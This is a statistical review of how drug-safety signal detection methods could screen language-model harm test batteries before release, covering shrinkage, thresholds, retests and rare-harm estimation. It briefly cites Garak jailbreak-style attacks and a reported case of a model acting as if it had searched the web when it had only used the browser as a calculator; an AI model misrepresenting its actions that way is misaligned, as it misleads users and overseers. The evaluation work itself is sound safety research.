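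The best evidence on how well statistical methods detect known side effects comes from Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*. They tested 15 rules, based on five statistics, on 220 products in seven databases (four company, one national and two international). Performance depended strongly on the thresholds. The choice of statistic made no appreciable difference to the achievable combinations of sensitivity and precision, and no method beat all the others.

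Candore (2016) concludes in *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance*, a presentation on the EMA's own database, that a suitable threshold for the reporting odds ratio, a close relative of the PRR, can approximate any of the methods tested, including EB05. According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, the European research program behind the seven-database comparison concluded that regulators can choose the statistic mainly for ease of use, then set the threshold by weighing early detection against the number of flags and the staff available to review them.

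A minimum number of reports turns out to be especially effective. For the reporting odds ratio, Candore gives these results:

| Minimum reports | Sensitivity | Precision | Correct flags per 1,000 known side effects | False flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 40.6% | 11.0% | 406 | about 3,280 |
| 5 | 35.6% | 15.3% | 356 | about 1,970 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages. The higher minimum avoids about 26 false leads for each side effect it misses. The corresponding figure in the study by Hochberg and colleagues is 13, but the databases and reference sets differ, so the figures don't show which approach is better. Raising the required lower confidence limit was less efficient because it reduced sensitivity appreciably for a limited reduction in false flags.

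A minimum count can stand in for shrinkage because both mainly discount pairs with few reports. A minimum count is cruder, since it treats four reports the same way whether the tester expected 0.01 or 2, but it doesn't require estimating a prior.

The EMA adopted a minimum of five reports for most drugs and kept three for those under additional monitoring. Candore reports that the new procedures cut the number of highlighted pairs from 134,396 to 74,707, while validated signals rose from three to seven. Ten validated signals in total are too few to show that detection improved, and the agency had also made several other changes, such as excluding reports from litigation.

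### Does shrinkage delay detection?

Hauben and Reich's results suggest that the PRR flags side effects earlier than the other method. Of the 40 side effects that both methods flagged, the PRR flagged 32 first and tied on the other eight, with timing measured to the nearest year. It was at least two years earlier for 23 of them and more than ten years earlier for one.

Part of that lead came from very small counts. The PRR flagged first or alone in 69 cases, with only one report in 12 of them and two reports in another 12. Requiring at least three reports would have delayed or removed those 24 flags. The other 45 were based on three or more reports.

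A worked example shows how the threshold and the shrinkage combine. Suppose a drug makes an event three times as common, and the database would normally receive two reports of the pair a year. If the count stays at exactly three times the expected number, each rule raises its first flag after roughly this long (the EB05 rules use a Gamma(2, 2) prior):

| Rule | Expected count at first flag | Time to flag |
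| --- | --- | --- |
| PRR above 2, chi-squared above 4 | 1.5 | 9 months |
| Unshrunk ratio, lower 5% limit above 1 | 1.3 | 8 months |
| EB05 above 1 | 2.0 | 1 year |
| Unshrunk ratio, lower 5% limit above 2 | 6.9 | 3.4 years |
| EB05 above 2 | 11 | 5.6 years |

Shrinkage delays detection by about four months with a threshold of 1 and by more than two years with a threshold of 2. The delay is longer at 2 because the prior lowers the estimate when the ratio in the data is not far above the threshold. Even without shrinkage, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 adds nearly three years. The rules Hauben and Reich chose would therefore be expected to produce a gap like the one they found, and a lower EB05 threshold would have closed most of it.

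Ahmed and colleagues provide some support from real reports. They screened the French database month by month from 1996 to 2002 with five rules, including lower limits for the PRR and for the gamma-Poisson score. The best rule, on both the number of reference signals found and the time to detection, used the same gamma-Poisson model but flagged pairs by their posterior probability of no association. Its cutoff was set to keep the estimated false discovery rate at 5%. It found 87% of the reference signals with more than three reports, on average 15.8 months before the committee opened its investigation. That figure excludes the sparsest signals, which are the hardest to find. Ahmed had also helped develop rules of this type, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

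More recent results from Haguinet and colleagues address a slightly different question, because even their method without borrowing between events shrinks each estimate toward no association. Borrowing detected side effects earlier on average, but the two methods raised their first flag in the same quarter for 812 of the 1,167 side effects that both found. Borrowing had the higher Youden's index until the second quarter of 2018, then lost its advantage as reports accumulated. Over the whole period, the method without borrowing had the higher index in about three-quarters of resampled reference sets.

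The timing of that advantage matters for harm batteries because they always have to work with early, sparse data. A drug database keeps growing, so a strict rule that misses a side effect this year may catch it in a few years. But a harm battery gives only one set of counts before a release decision, so a strict rule that misses a harm won't catch it later unless the tester runs more prompts.

### How far the record carries over

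Besides unknown exposure, spontaneous reports have other problems that a harm battery avoids. In *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports*, Bangard, Svendsen and colleagues (2026) point out that many side effects go unreported and that reports often omit some of the drugs a patient took. Publicity can also distort the counts, because a warning about a drug prompts doctors to report the event it describes. Tan and colleagues add that the databases lack natural controls, because everyone in them took a drug.

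In a test battery, the tester controls the prompts and grades every output. If a news story makes the tester worry about one harm and write more prompts for it, the number of prompts rises along with the number of harmful outputs, so the rate of harm need not change. Harder prompts would raise the rate, but they would affect the old model too.

Because of this difference, the drug results probably overstate the false alarms to expect when testing an AI model. Shrinkage corrects for chance, but it can do little about a ratio that is high because of publicity or because sicker patients take the drug. In the study by Hochberg and colleagues, 88% of the gamma-Poisson flags had no outside support, and chance is unlikely to explain many of them at the strict thresholds in common use. Screening methods that correct for confounding, or for the way one drug's many reports can hide another's signal,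 tend to do better on drug data. In a test battery with a reliable grader and varied prompts, chance would cause a larger share of the false alarms, so shrinkage could remove more of them.

The gamma-Poisson model performed well in France, but on a far larger table, so those results are weak evidence of how it would perform with a prior fitted to 40 categories.

Candore and colleagues found that the relative performance of two rules was similar across databases, but absolute performance depended on the database. For example, Haguinet and colleagues' method without borrowing had a sensitivity of 50%, while the same type of score averaged 30% in the earlier European research, which used older data and a different reference set. A developer can reasonably expect a higher minimum count to reduce both false alarms and detections, but has to measure the size of each effect on its own battery.

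Candore and colleagues also found that precision fell over the life of a product with every method they used. Something similar could happen to a mature test battery, where fewer categories get worse with each release. If the rate of harmful outputs had tripled in only one of 40 categories, a cutoff of six harmful outputs would make more than half of all flags false.

The EMA keeps a list of serious events that drugs are known to cause, and highlights reports of them even when the statistics show nothing unusual. Candore found that 14.2% of the highlighted pairs that the statistical rule had missed were known side effects, close to the rule's own precision of 15.3%. Highlighting fatal cases in the same way had a precision of only 2.4%. A battery could easily use a similar list of severe harms, which would work best if it were short and specific.

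### A reference set of confirmed model harms

To run the same kind of test on harm batteries, developers would need a record of past releases. For each release, the record would hold the battery's counts from before the release decision and later evidence of which categories had really become worse. That evidence has to come from outside the battery, because if developers used the original counts to help decide which harms were real, methods that follow those counts closely would look better than they are.

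Developers have an advantage over drug regulators because they can repeat the experiment. If one model produces harmful outputs in a category at a rate of 0.2% and the other at twice that rate, running each on 20,000 fresh prompts would produce about 40 harmful outputs from the first and 80 from the second, which is a clear difference. This can confirm an increase on test prompts within days, but finding out whether users encountered the harm requires incident reports or samples of real conversations.

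The large runs also have to cover unflagged categories. If the developer checks only flagged ones, it will never record a missed harm, and every method will appear to have perfect sensitivity. Checking every unflagged category would be expensive, so the developer could check a random quarter of them and count each missed harm as four.

A correct flag can also look like a false alarm if it leads the developer to retrain the model, because the harm may then never appear in the released version. The developer should therefore confirm the increase on the flagged version before changing it.

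The set would need about 96 confirmed increases to measure a sensitivity near 50% to within ten percentage points. If four of 40 categories become worse in a typical release, collecting that many would take 24 releases, or more if the same categories keep failing. A single developer would need years to do this, so several would have to pool their records under common definitions of harm. Developers could also add increases of known size by deliberately weakening a model's safeguards in chosen categories, but these artificial failures may be easier to detect than the ones that arise in ordinary training.

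## Tests on language model evaluations

No developer seems to have published such a record, so the evidence from language models comes from ordinary benchmarks, which measure how often a model answers correctly or gives in to an attack. Studies using these benchmarks can show whether borrowing strength works on language model data. But most measure how accurate the estimates are, not how well a method detects an increase, and few of the rates they estimate are close to zero.

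### Shrinking toward a prediction

Fogliato and colleagues ran an early test with four small models and 12 multiple-choice datasets, each with from 40 to more than 200 subgroups. They drew a small sample of questions from each dataset, estimated accuracy in every subgroup, and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full dataset. They repeated this 1,000 times.

Their method moves each subgroup's accuracy toward a prediction, not toward one common mean. A regression makes the prediction from the text of the questions, the language model's confidence in its answers, and the identity of the model and the task. The estimate is then

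[A / (A + σ²)] × observed accuracy + [σ² / (A + σ²)] × predicted accuracy

Here σ² is the sampling variance of the observed accuracy, and A is the variance of the true accuracies around the predictions. Suppose a model answers eight of ten questions about running correctly, and the regression predicts 60%. The sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.016. If A is 0.004, the observed 80% gets a weight of 20%, and the estimate is 64%.

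To estimate A, Fogliato and colleagues fit the regression to half of the data, predict the other half, and average the squared errors. Part of that average is sampling noise, so they subtract the sampling variance to get A. Without the split, a flexible regression could fit the noise, which would make A too small and the shrinkage too strong.

On average, the mean squared error was about 30% lower than for separate estimates and 20% lower than for the regression alone. The 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than those for separate estimates, and most of them still contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time. The gain was smaller when every subgroup had the same number of questions, typically 19% with ten questions per subgroup and 14% with 50.

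The method did worse than separate estimates on one test, which scored exact matches on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. The typical error was about 4.0 percentage points with shrinkage and 3.2 without it. Most BIG-bench subgroups were large, so the separate estimates were already precise. The regression alone was typically off by 14 points, so giving its predictions even a small weight increased the error.

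The regression also relied less on the questions' content than its design suggests. Removing the text features barely changed its accuracy, while removing the model's identity or its confidence scores changed it the most. In effect, the regression mostly predicted that a model would do about as well on one topic as on the others. This is a reason to doubt that the wording of harm categories would help much in predicting their rates.

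A tester would have to change the formula before using it on rare harms. Fogliato and colleagues estimate the sampling variance from each subgroup's own accuracy, so a category with no harmful outputs has an estimated variance of zero and its estimate stays at zero. The table shows the results of applying the formula to the 40 counts used earlier to fit the gamma prior, with a predicted harm ratio of 1 for every category.

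| Harmful outputs (2 expected) | Weight on the category's own data | Estimated harm ratio | Posterior mean under Gamma(2, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 29% | 1.43 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.60 | 2.50 |

The formula shrinks high counts the most and doesn't shrink categories with no observed harms, which is the opposite of what is needed to find harms. Calculating the variance from the expected rate instead of the observed rate would fix this and give every category in the table a weight of about 50%.

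### The claim about fewer than 20 observations

HiBayES, the framework from the UK AI Security Institute, has a hierarchical model with more levels. The number of correct answers in each subdomain follows a binomial distribution, and the log odds of a correct answer are

subdomain effect = domain effect + σ_s × z

where z is a standard normal variable and σ_s measures how much subdomains differ within a domain. Domain effects vary around an overall effect for the language model in the same way, and the models' effects vary around a common mean. Luettgau and colleagues claim that this gives robust estimates even with fewer than 20 observations per evaluation. They demonstrate the framework in three scenarios:

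| Scenario | Data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model, two domains | 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions | Accuracy of 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning |
| Two models, four benchmarks | 257 to 3,498 questions per benchmark | Similar differences to those found by t-tests |
| Four models on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents | 165 tasks, ten attempts per task, 11,650 attempts in total | Evidence that more reasoning effort helps |

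None of the scenarios tests the claim. The only small samples are the ten attempts at each GAIA task, and the conclusions there are based on thousands of attempts. Luettgau and colleagues also have no true rates to compare their estimates with, so they illustrate the method without measuring its errors.

Some of the example settings would be risky with sparse counts. In the first two scenarios, σ_s and its counterpart for domains each have a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which puts 95% of its probability below about 0.2. With thousands of questions, the data easily outweigh this prior. But suppose a category in a harm battery produces eight harmful outputs where the tester expected two, and the other categories average a harm ratio of 1. If the standard deviation between categories were 0.1 on the log odds scale, the estimated ratio would be about 1.06. At 0.2 it would be 1.25, still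 far below the 2.50 from the Gamma(2, 2) prior.

Their equivalence rule is also unsafe for rare harms. Two models count as equivalent when the narrower of their posterior intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose an old model produces 20 harmful outputs in 10,000, and a new model produces 1 in 125. With flat priors, the 95% intervals run from about 0.12% to 0.30% for the old model and from 0.03% to 3.7% for the new one. The models would count as equivalent, even though the new model's observed rate is four times as high and its true rate could be more than ten times as high.

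Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, included a HiBayES model in a simulation where the true overall success rate was 58.6%. The simulation had four groups with between 100 and 1,000 observations each. With the correct group weights, HiBayES estimated 57.5%, while an analysis with a flat prior and no borrowing between groups estimated 57.8%. Borrowing did no better with ten times as much data.

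This is only weak evidence against borrowing. The 90% intervals in the smaller simulation extended about three percentage points on either side, so a difference of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance. The simulation also measured error in the overall rate, whereas borrowing mainly helps with estimates for individual groups. But the simulation doesn't support the claim about small samples either, since even its smallest group had five times the 20 observations in question.

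### A range of priors

The same paper introduces HIP-LLM, a method that reports results for many priors instead of one. A language model's success rate in a subdomain follows a beta distribution:

θ ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν)

μ is the average success rate in the domain. ν measures how similar the subdomains are and controls the amount of shrinkage, like b in the gamma-Poisson model. The prior for μ is Beta(a, b) and the prior for ν is Gamma(c, d), but the analyst specifies a range instead of a single value for each of these four settings. The software fits the model with 160 combinations of the settings and reports the highest and lowest results.

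This is a systematic version of the earlier comparison of three gamma priors, but the analyst must still choose the limits of the range. In most of their experiments, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues let a and b vary from 1 to 12. The lowest average failure rate under these priors is 1/13, or 7.7%, almost 40 times the comparison rate in the example battery. A tester would need a range that includes priors concentrated near zero.

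The HIP-LLM paper fitted its model to results from four commercial models on two coding and two reading benchmarks, with failure rates from 9% to 58%. The true rates for these data are unknown. In the simulation, HIP-LLM's estimates for the smaller samples ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, below the true value of 58.6%. The published results for the larger samples contain an error, because the median estimates in two of the three settings lie below the lower end of their 90% intervals.

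HIP-LLM also predicts the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. This prediction is useful for describing a category where testing found no harmful outputs, and the gamma-Poisson model can make it too. Under a Gamma(2, 2) prior, a category with no harmful outputs in 1,000 has the posterior Gamma(2, 4). The chance that the next 1,000 outputs are all harmless is (4/6)², or 44%. For the next 10,000, it is (4/24)², or 2.8%.

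### Similar prompts and new prompts

Unlike the studies above, which borrow information across topics, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) borrow it across similar prompts within one test. A workshop at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference accepted their paper, *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. The paper is the closest of these studies to safety testing because it uses four attacks from Garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. One attack hides instructions in a translation task, and another tries to make the model write code that calls for nonexistent software packages.

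The method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups prompts with similar lists into clusters. All prompts in a cluster share one probability of a successful attack, which has a flat prior. Because the number of clusters is uncertain, the method averages over many possible cluster counts and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. The overall success rate is the average across clusters, so 20 versions of one prompt don't count 20 times.

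Llewellyn and colleagues tested two models with 2.8 billion parameters, using 36 to 64 prompts per attack and 25 outputs per prompt. Clustering cut the mean absolute error of the predictions by 4% to 73%, depending on the attack and the model. It also narrowed the gap between the two models on an attack that asks for terminal control codes. The raw success rates were 31% and 21%, while the clustered estimates were 26% and 24%. Standard methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

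Llewellyn and colleagues chose attacks that sometimes succeed, so their data include no test with a rate near zero. The software package attack succeeded least often, at about 4%, and clustering cut the error there by 20% to 25%. Giving every prompt its own probability raised the estimated success rate for this attack from 4% to 7%, because a flat prior keeps the estimate for each prompt well above zero even after 25 failed attacks. Clustering reduced this problem by basing each probability on more outputs. But at the example battery's comparison rate of 0.2%, a twentieth of this attack's rate, the prior would overwhelm the data unless the clusters were very large.

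Dependence between prompts matters most when the tester wants to generalize beyond the prompts tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on all similar questions (generalized accuracy).

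One study estimates generalized accuracy with a mixed model that treats each question's difficulty as a draw from a shared distribution. In a simulation and in an evaluation of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, the mixed model's accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on the mixed model's assumptions about how difficulty varies, some of which the analyst can check.

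NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on similar questions. This distinction matters for an alarm rule. Suppose the old model always produces harmful outputs on two prompts in a category, and the new model always does so on the same two plus two more. The harmful rate on these prompts has certainly doubled. But only two prompts separate the models, and if the models were equally safe across the whole category, both would count against the new model 25% of the time.

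A mixed model can also show whether failures are concentrated in a few prompts or occur occasionally across many. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench tasks, one about data tables and one about logical fallacies. They tended to get the same table question right or wrong every time, but were less consistent on each logic question. Luettgau and colleagues found even more consistency on GAIA, where models usually passed or failed all their attempts at a task. If harmful outputs are similarly consistent, the tester needs new prompts rather than more repeats of the same ones.

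### Accurate estimates and detected harms

The table compares the studies on the two points that matter most for a harm battery.

| Study | Rates in the data | Check against a known or held-out result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Accuracy of small models on multiple-choice questions | Accuracy on the full dataset |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Success rates of 47% and 84% in the first scenario | None |
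| Llewellyn and colleagues | Attack success from about 4% to 70% | Results on held-out prompts |
| Keller and colleagues | Accuracy of leading models on general benchmarks | Simulation |
| Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues | Failure rates from 9% to 58% | Simulation with a 41% failure rate |

None of these tests counts how often a method detects a raised rate or flags an unchanged one. A method can greatly reduce squared error and still miss every raised rate. Suppose 39 categories have a harm ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 4, with two harmful outputs expected in each at the comparison rate. The raw ratios have an expected total squared error of 21.5. Ignoring the data and reporting a ratio of 1 for every category would cut the error by 58%, to 9, but would never detect the raised rate. Shrinkage with the Gamma(2, 2) prior has an expected error of 7.6, only slightly lower than the error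 from ignoring the data.

Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They warn against minimizing average error when only some subgroups matter. They also caution that their intervals have the right coverage only on average, which could mislead anyone who uses them for hypothesis tests, such as alarm rules.

Two later papers use more closely related methods. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of beta distributions to repeated tests of one AI system, much as DuMouchel's model uses a mixture of gammas, but it estimates success over repeated attempts and sensitivity to prompt wording. Its estimates from five trials per task closely follow those from 80. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies mixed models and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to benchmarks, including one on safety, but it measures accuracy and consistency.

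Other researchers study very low rates of harmful behavior. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) argues that direct testing lacks the resolution to estimate the probability of rare, severe behavior. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that some prompts produce a harmful output only after 10,000 or more tries. Both papers develop methods for estimating small probabilities rather than for comparing dozens of categories. No one appears to have published a test of a gamma-Poisson screen on a battery of harm evaluations before a model's release.

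### An experiment with planted harms

A direct test would plant increases of known size in a battery and count how many each method finds. The battery needs categories of different sizes, because otherwise the EB05 rule is just a raw cutoff. One possible battery has 20 categories with 1,000 prompts each and 20 with 125 each.

The experimenter could start with a released model and a copy of it without safeguards. For each prompt, the experimenter stores ten outputs from the released model and one expert-confirmed harmful output from the copy, for about 250,000 outputs in total. Experts also check the released model's outputs, or at least those that an automated grader flags and a random sample of the rest. The stored outputs then serve as the whole population, so each category's true rate is the share of its outputs that are harmful, apart from any harms the experts missed.

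A computer builds each battery by drawing one of the released model's ten outputs for each prompt to represent the old model, then drawing again to represent the new one. In the planted categories, each of the new model's outputs has a small probability of being replaced with the harmful one. If the released model's harm rate is 0.2%, a replacement probability of 0.4% triples it. In every other category, the true harm ratio is exactly 1. The computer can build 10,000 batteries this way without running the model again.

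The screening methods should receive the automated grader's labels, including its errors, and their results should be judged against the experts' labels. In some batteries, the replacements should be concentrated in groups of near-duplicate prompts instead of spread at random, to imitate a model with a specific weakness. The number of planted categories should also vary, from none to nearly all, because borrowing information across categories causes the most false alarms when most categories have become worse.

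The methods to compare include raw ratios, p-values with and without a correction, and the gamma-Poisson model with a prior fixed in advance, a prior fitted to each battery, and a full Bayesian fit. A two-component mixture and a model with groups would complete the list. Drug safety studies often confused the effect of a method with the effect of its threshold, so the experimenter should first set a common limit on false alarms. The choice of baseline also matters, as a calculation for the proposed battery shows. Each rule here has the loosest threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm below 20% when nothing has changed, with a comparison rate of 0.2% and exact expected counts:

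| Rule | Harmful outputs needed, 1,000 prompts | Harmful outputs needed, 125 prompts | Chance of at least one false alarm | Tripled categories detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw ratio above 8 | 17 | 3 | 4% | 2% |
| p-value below 0.5% | 7 | 3 | 13% | 22% |
| EB05 above 1, Gamma(2, 2) prior | 7 | 4 | 9% | 20% |

The raw ratio does badly because the small categories force up the threshold for every category. P-values do about as well as EB05 without using data from other categories, so the tenfold improvement in detection over raw ratios in this example comes from allowing for exposure. A study that compared shrinkage only with raw ratios could not show this. To beat p-values, a shrinkage model has to get useful information from the other categories. Some batteries should therefore plant increases in related categories and others should scatter them, to show how much a grouped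 model gains when its groups are right and loses when they are wrong.

The experimenter should report detection rates separately for large and small categories. EB05's average detection rate of 20% combines 39% in the large categories with less than 1% in the small ones. P-values have a detection rate of 4% in the small categories, so a tester who worries most about harms with few prompts would have a reason to prefer p-values.

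One team should plant increases in harm, and another should choose the priors, groups and thresholds without knowing which categories the first team changed. Even then, the results will favor methods whose priors resemble the planted increases. For instance, if every planted increase triples a category's harm rate, the experiment cannot show how a heavy-tailed prior performs when one category becomes 20 times worse. Developers could make the test more realistic by planting increases of the sizes they have measured between past releases.

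## Retesting before the release decision

Testers won't know how far to trust a screening method until someone runs such an experiment. They can still check its individual results by testing the flagged categories again on new prompts. For categories with no harmful outputs, they instead need to estimate how much harm the test could have missed.

### Why a flag calls for new data

A category can cross an alarm threshold because its harm rate is high, because its count was high by chance, or both. Suppose a tester expects two harmful outputs in a category and flags it at seven or more. If the category's harm rate has tripled, it averages six harmful outputs over all runs but 8.4 over flagged runs. Its raw harm ratio (observed over expected) therefore averages 4.2 in flagged runs, although the true ratio is 3. If the harm rate hasn't changed, the raw ratio still averages 3.7 in flagged runs.

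Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (Xu, Craiu and Sun, 2011) points out that genetic effects estimated from the sample in which they were discovered are often grossly inflated compared with estimates from follow-up samples.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the posterior needs no correction for this selection bias when the true effects come from the prior. The paper also compares estimates from 167 online experiments at Meta with the results of repeating each experiment on a new sample. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% but pulled the best results too far toward the mean. A version that shrinks extreme results less reduced the error by 21%. A prior fitted to 40 harm categories could easily cause the same excessive shrinkage,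 whereas an estimate from new data alone doesn't depend on the prior.

Adding the old counts to the new ones brings the bias back. Suppose the tester runs 5,000 new prompts in a category that had seven harmful outputs in its first 1,000. At the comparison rate of 0.2%, 6,000 prompts would produce 12 harmful outputs on average, and an unchanged category that had not been selected would reach 19 or more only 3.7% of the time. But this category already has seven, so 12 more would bring it to 19. At the same rate, the new prompts would produce ten on average, and 12 or more 30% of the time. The pass or fail decision should therefore use only the new counts.

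Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, add that the right correction depends on the purpose. In their simulations of experiments that compare treatments, uncorrected averages were best for choosing a treatment, even when they predicted its performance poorly. Harm batteries differ because raw ratios favor the smallest categories, but selection and measurement can still be treated separately, with the first pass selecting categories to investigate and the retest measuring how bad they are.

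### A retest with 5,000 prompts

With 5,000 new prompts, the tester expects ten harmful outputs at the comparison rate and 25 at a harm ratio of 2.5. The cutoff determines how often each kind of error occurs:

| Harmful outputs needed to confirm the flag | Unchanged category confirmed | Doubled rate confirmed | Ratio of 2.5 confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 8% | 90% | 99% |
| 17 | 3% | 78% | 96% |
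| 20 | 0.3% | 53% | 87% |

A cutoff of 17 works well for a ratio of 2.5 but would miss more than a fifth of doubled rates. A tester who wants to catch doubled rates needs more prompts or a lower cutoff.

The retest cannot recover harms that the first pass missed. If the first pass requires seven harmful outputs, it will flag a category with a ratio of 2.5 only 24% of the time. But because the retest removes most false alarms, the first pass can be less strict. The table shows the combined results for the 40-category example, with a retest cutoff of 17:

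| First-pass cutoff | Categories retested if nothing has changed | Chance of a confirmed false alarm if nothing has changed | Ratio of 2.5 flagged and confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.5% | 23% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 5.5% | 54% |
| 4 | 5.7 | 14% | 71% |

A first-pass cutoff of seven with no retest would raise at least one false alarm in 17% of batteries where nothing has changed. A cutoff of four followed by a retest raises slightly fewer false alarms and detects three times as many of these increases. In a typical unchanged battery, the retest adds about 29,000 prompts to the 40,000 in the first pass. With a cutoff of five, it adds about 11,000.

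These figures assume that the tester knows the comparison rate exactly, so the old model should answer each of the 5,000 prompts several times. If it answered each prompt only once, and the two models were equally safe and produced 27 harmful outputs in total, there would be a 12% chance that the new model produced 17 or more of them.

The new prompts should come from the same process as the first set, because small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports an experiment in which another AI model reworded harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from less than one in a million to 19%. If testers base the new prompts on those that failed in the first pass, they will probably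 get a higher harm rate from both models, and the old comparison rate will no longer apply.

The tester can stop as soon as the 17th harmful output appears, since later outputs cannot reverse the decision. At a ratio of 2.5, this takes about 3,400 outputs on average. (The raw rate from a test that stops this way runs slightly high.)

Repeating the retest until the model passes makes it more likely that a harmful category will pass by chance. A category with a doubled harm rate has a 22% chance of passing one retest, but a 71% chance of passing at least one of five. Similarly, Mudd and colleagues note that their own method needs a correction for selection if analysts test one change several times and use only the experiments that met the launch criteria. If a developer retrains the model after a failed retest, the new version needs its own test, including in categories that passed before.

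### Categories with no harmful outputs

Retesting a clean category takes many more outputs than retesting a flagged one. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 clean outputs to show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below one in 10,000. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version of this bound, which requires about 36,900.

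Borrowing from other categories cannot make up for missing outputs. Suppose all 40 categories in the battery are clean, with 1,000 outputs each. The 40,000 clean outputs put an upper limit of 0.0075% on the average rate. But one category could account for all of that average, with a rate of 40 × 0.0075% = 0.3%, the same limit that its own 1,000 outputs give.

A fitted gamma-Poisson model would not show this uncertainty. When every count is zero, the best-fitting prior puts all its weight on a harm ratio of zero, so the estimated rate is exactly zero in every category. A prior fixed at Gamma(2, 2) instead overestimates very low rates. Because its mean ratio is 1, the tester would need about 46,000 clean outputs before the posterior gave a 95% probability that the rate was below one in 10,000.

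Even a large clean sample may not reproduce the conditions that cause a harm. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI uses to predict how often a new model will misbehave. The new model writes the next reply in real conversations that users had with an earlier model. For GPT-5.4, the largest error involved calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate after release was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. At the predicted rate, a sample of 30,000 replies would have a 60% chance of containing no cases, although the product would produce about 11 in the same number of replies.

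This kind of testing cannot reliably detect very rare harms. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it.

### Choosing which prompts to run again

If new prompts are scarce, the tester can generate more outputs from existing ones. The simplest approach is to run every prompt equally often.

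Longjohn and colleagues tested a method that chooses prompts one at a time. After each output, it updates the posterior for that prompt and picks the next prompt to reduce overall uncertainty as much as possible. With 80 prompts that compared two models' answers, uncertainty fell faster than when they cycled through the prompts. They found no significant advantage with 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse, a case that resembles a harm battery. The model refused nearly all of these requests more than 95% of the time, so all the methods mostly sampled the same prompts.

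Prompts that look equally safe may differ in ways their wording can predict. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, generated five outputs for each of 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, then 150 more in a separate run. They trained a predictor on the first results and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed.

| Tested model | Prompts with no failures in five outputs | Failed at least once in 150 more | Share of these failures in the top-ranked 10% |
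| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4,923 | 790 (16.0%) | 25.4% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 5,610 | 214 (3.8%) | 18.7% |

A random 10% of the prompts would contain about 10% of the hidden failures. Most of the improvement over random selection did not require a trained predictor. For Qwen, ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed found 2.4 times as many failures as random selection, and the predictor found 2.5 times as many.

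Grading errors could explain some of the hidden failures. If a grader wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless outputs, about 14% of safe prompts would appear to fail at least once in 150 outputs. Gemma's figure was lower, so the grader probably did better than that, at least on Gemma's outputs. But when one of the researchers scored 200 responses, only 81% of the grader's failure labels were correct, and the grader caught 76% of the failures. Experts should therefore confirm each new failure.

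The ranking also leaves most hidden failures outside the top 10%, and Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score does not establish safety. The tester cannot use the failure rate among top-ranked prompts as the rate for the category, because those prompts were selected for being likely to fail.

### Estimating very rare outputs

Other methods estimate the chance of a harmful output that ordinary sampling would rarely find. Importance sampling samples from a less safe version of the model, which produces harmful outputs more often. It then weights each output by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it.

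*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested this on five small models with 313 harmful requests. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request but used only a tenth to a twentieth as many. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. Such methods are needed because testing each request once can miss many harmful answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with its most probable wording, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 random samples.

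The method needs access to the model's weights, which the developer has but most outside testers do not. It also depends on an automated judge, which can make mistakes. The paper reports accurate predictions of the highest risk among unseen requests, but it randomly split reworded versions of the same requests between the data used to make the predictions and the unseen requests used to test them. Many of the unseen requests were therefore very similar to ones already in the data, so the result is weak evidence that the predictions would be accurate on new topics.

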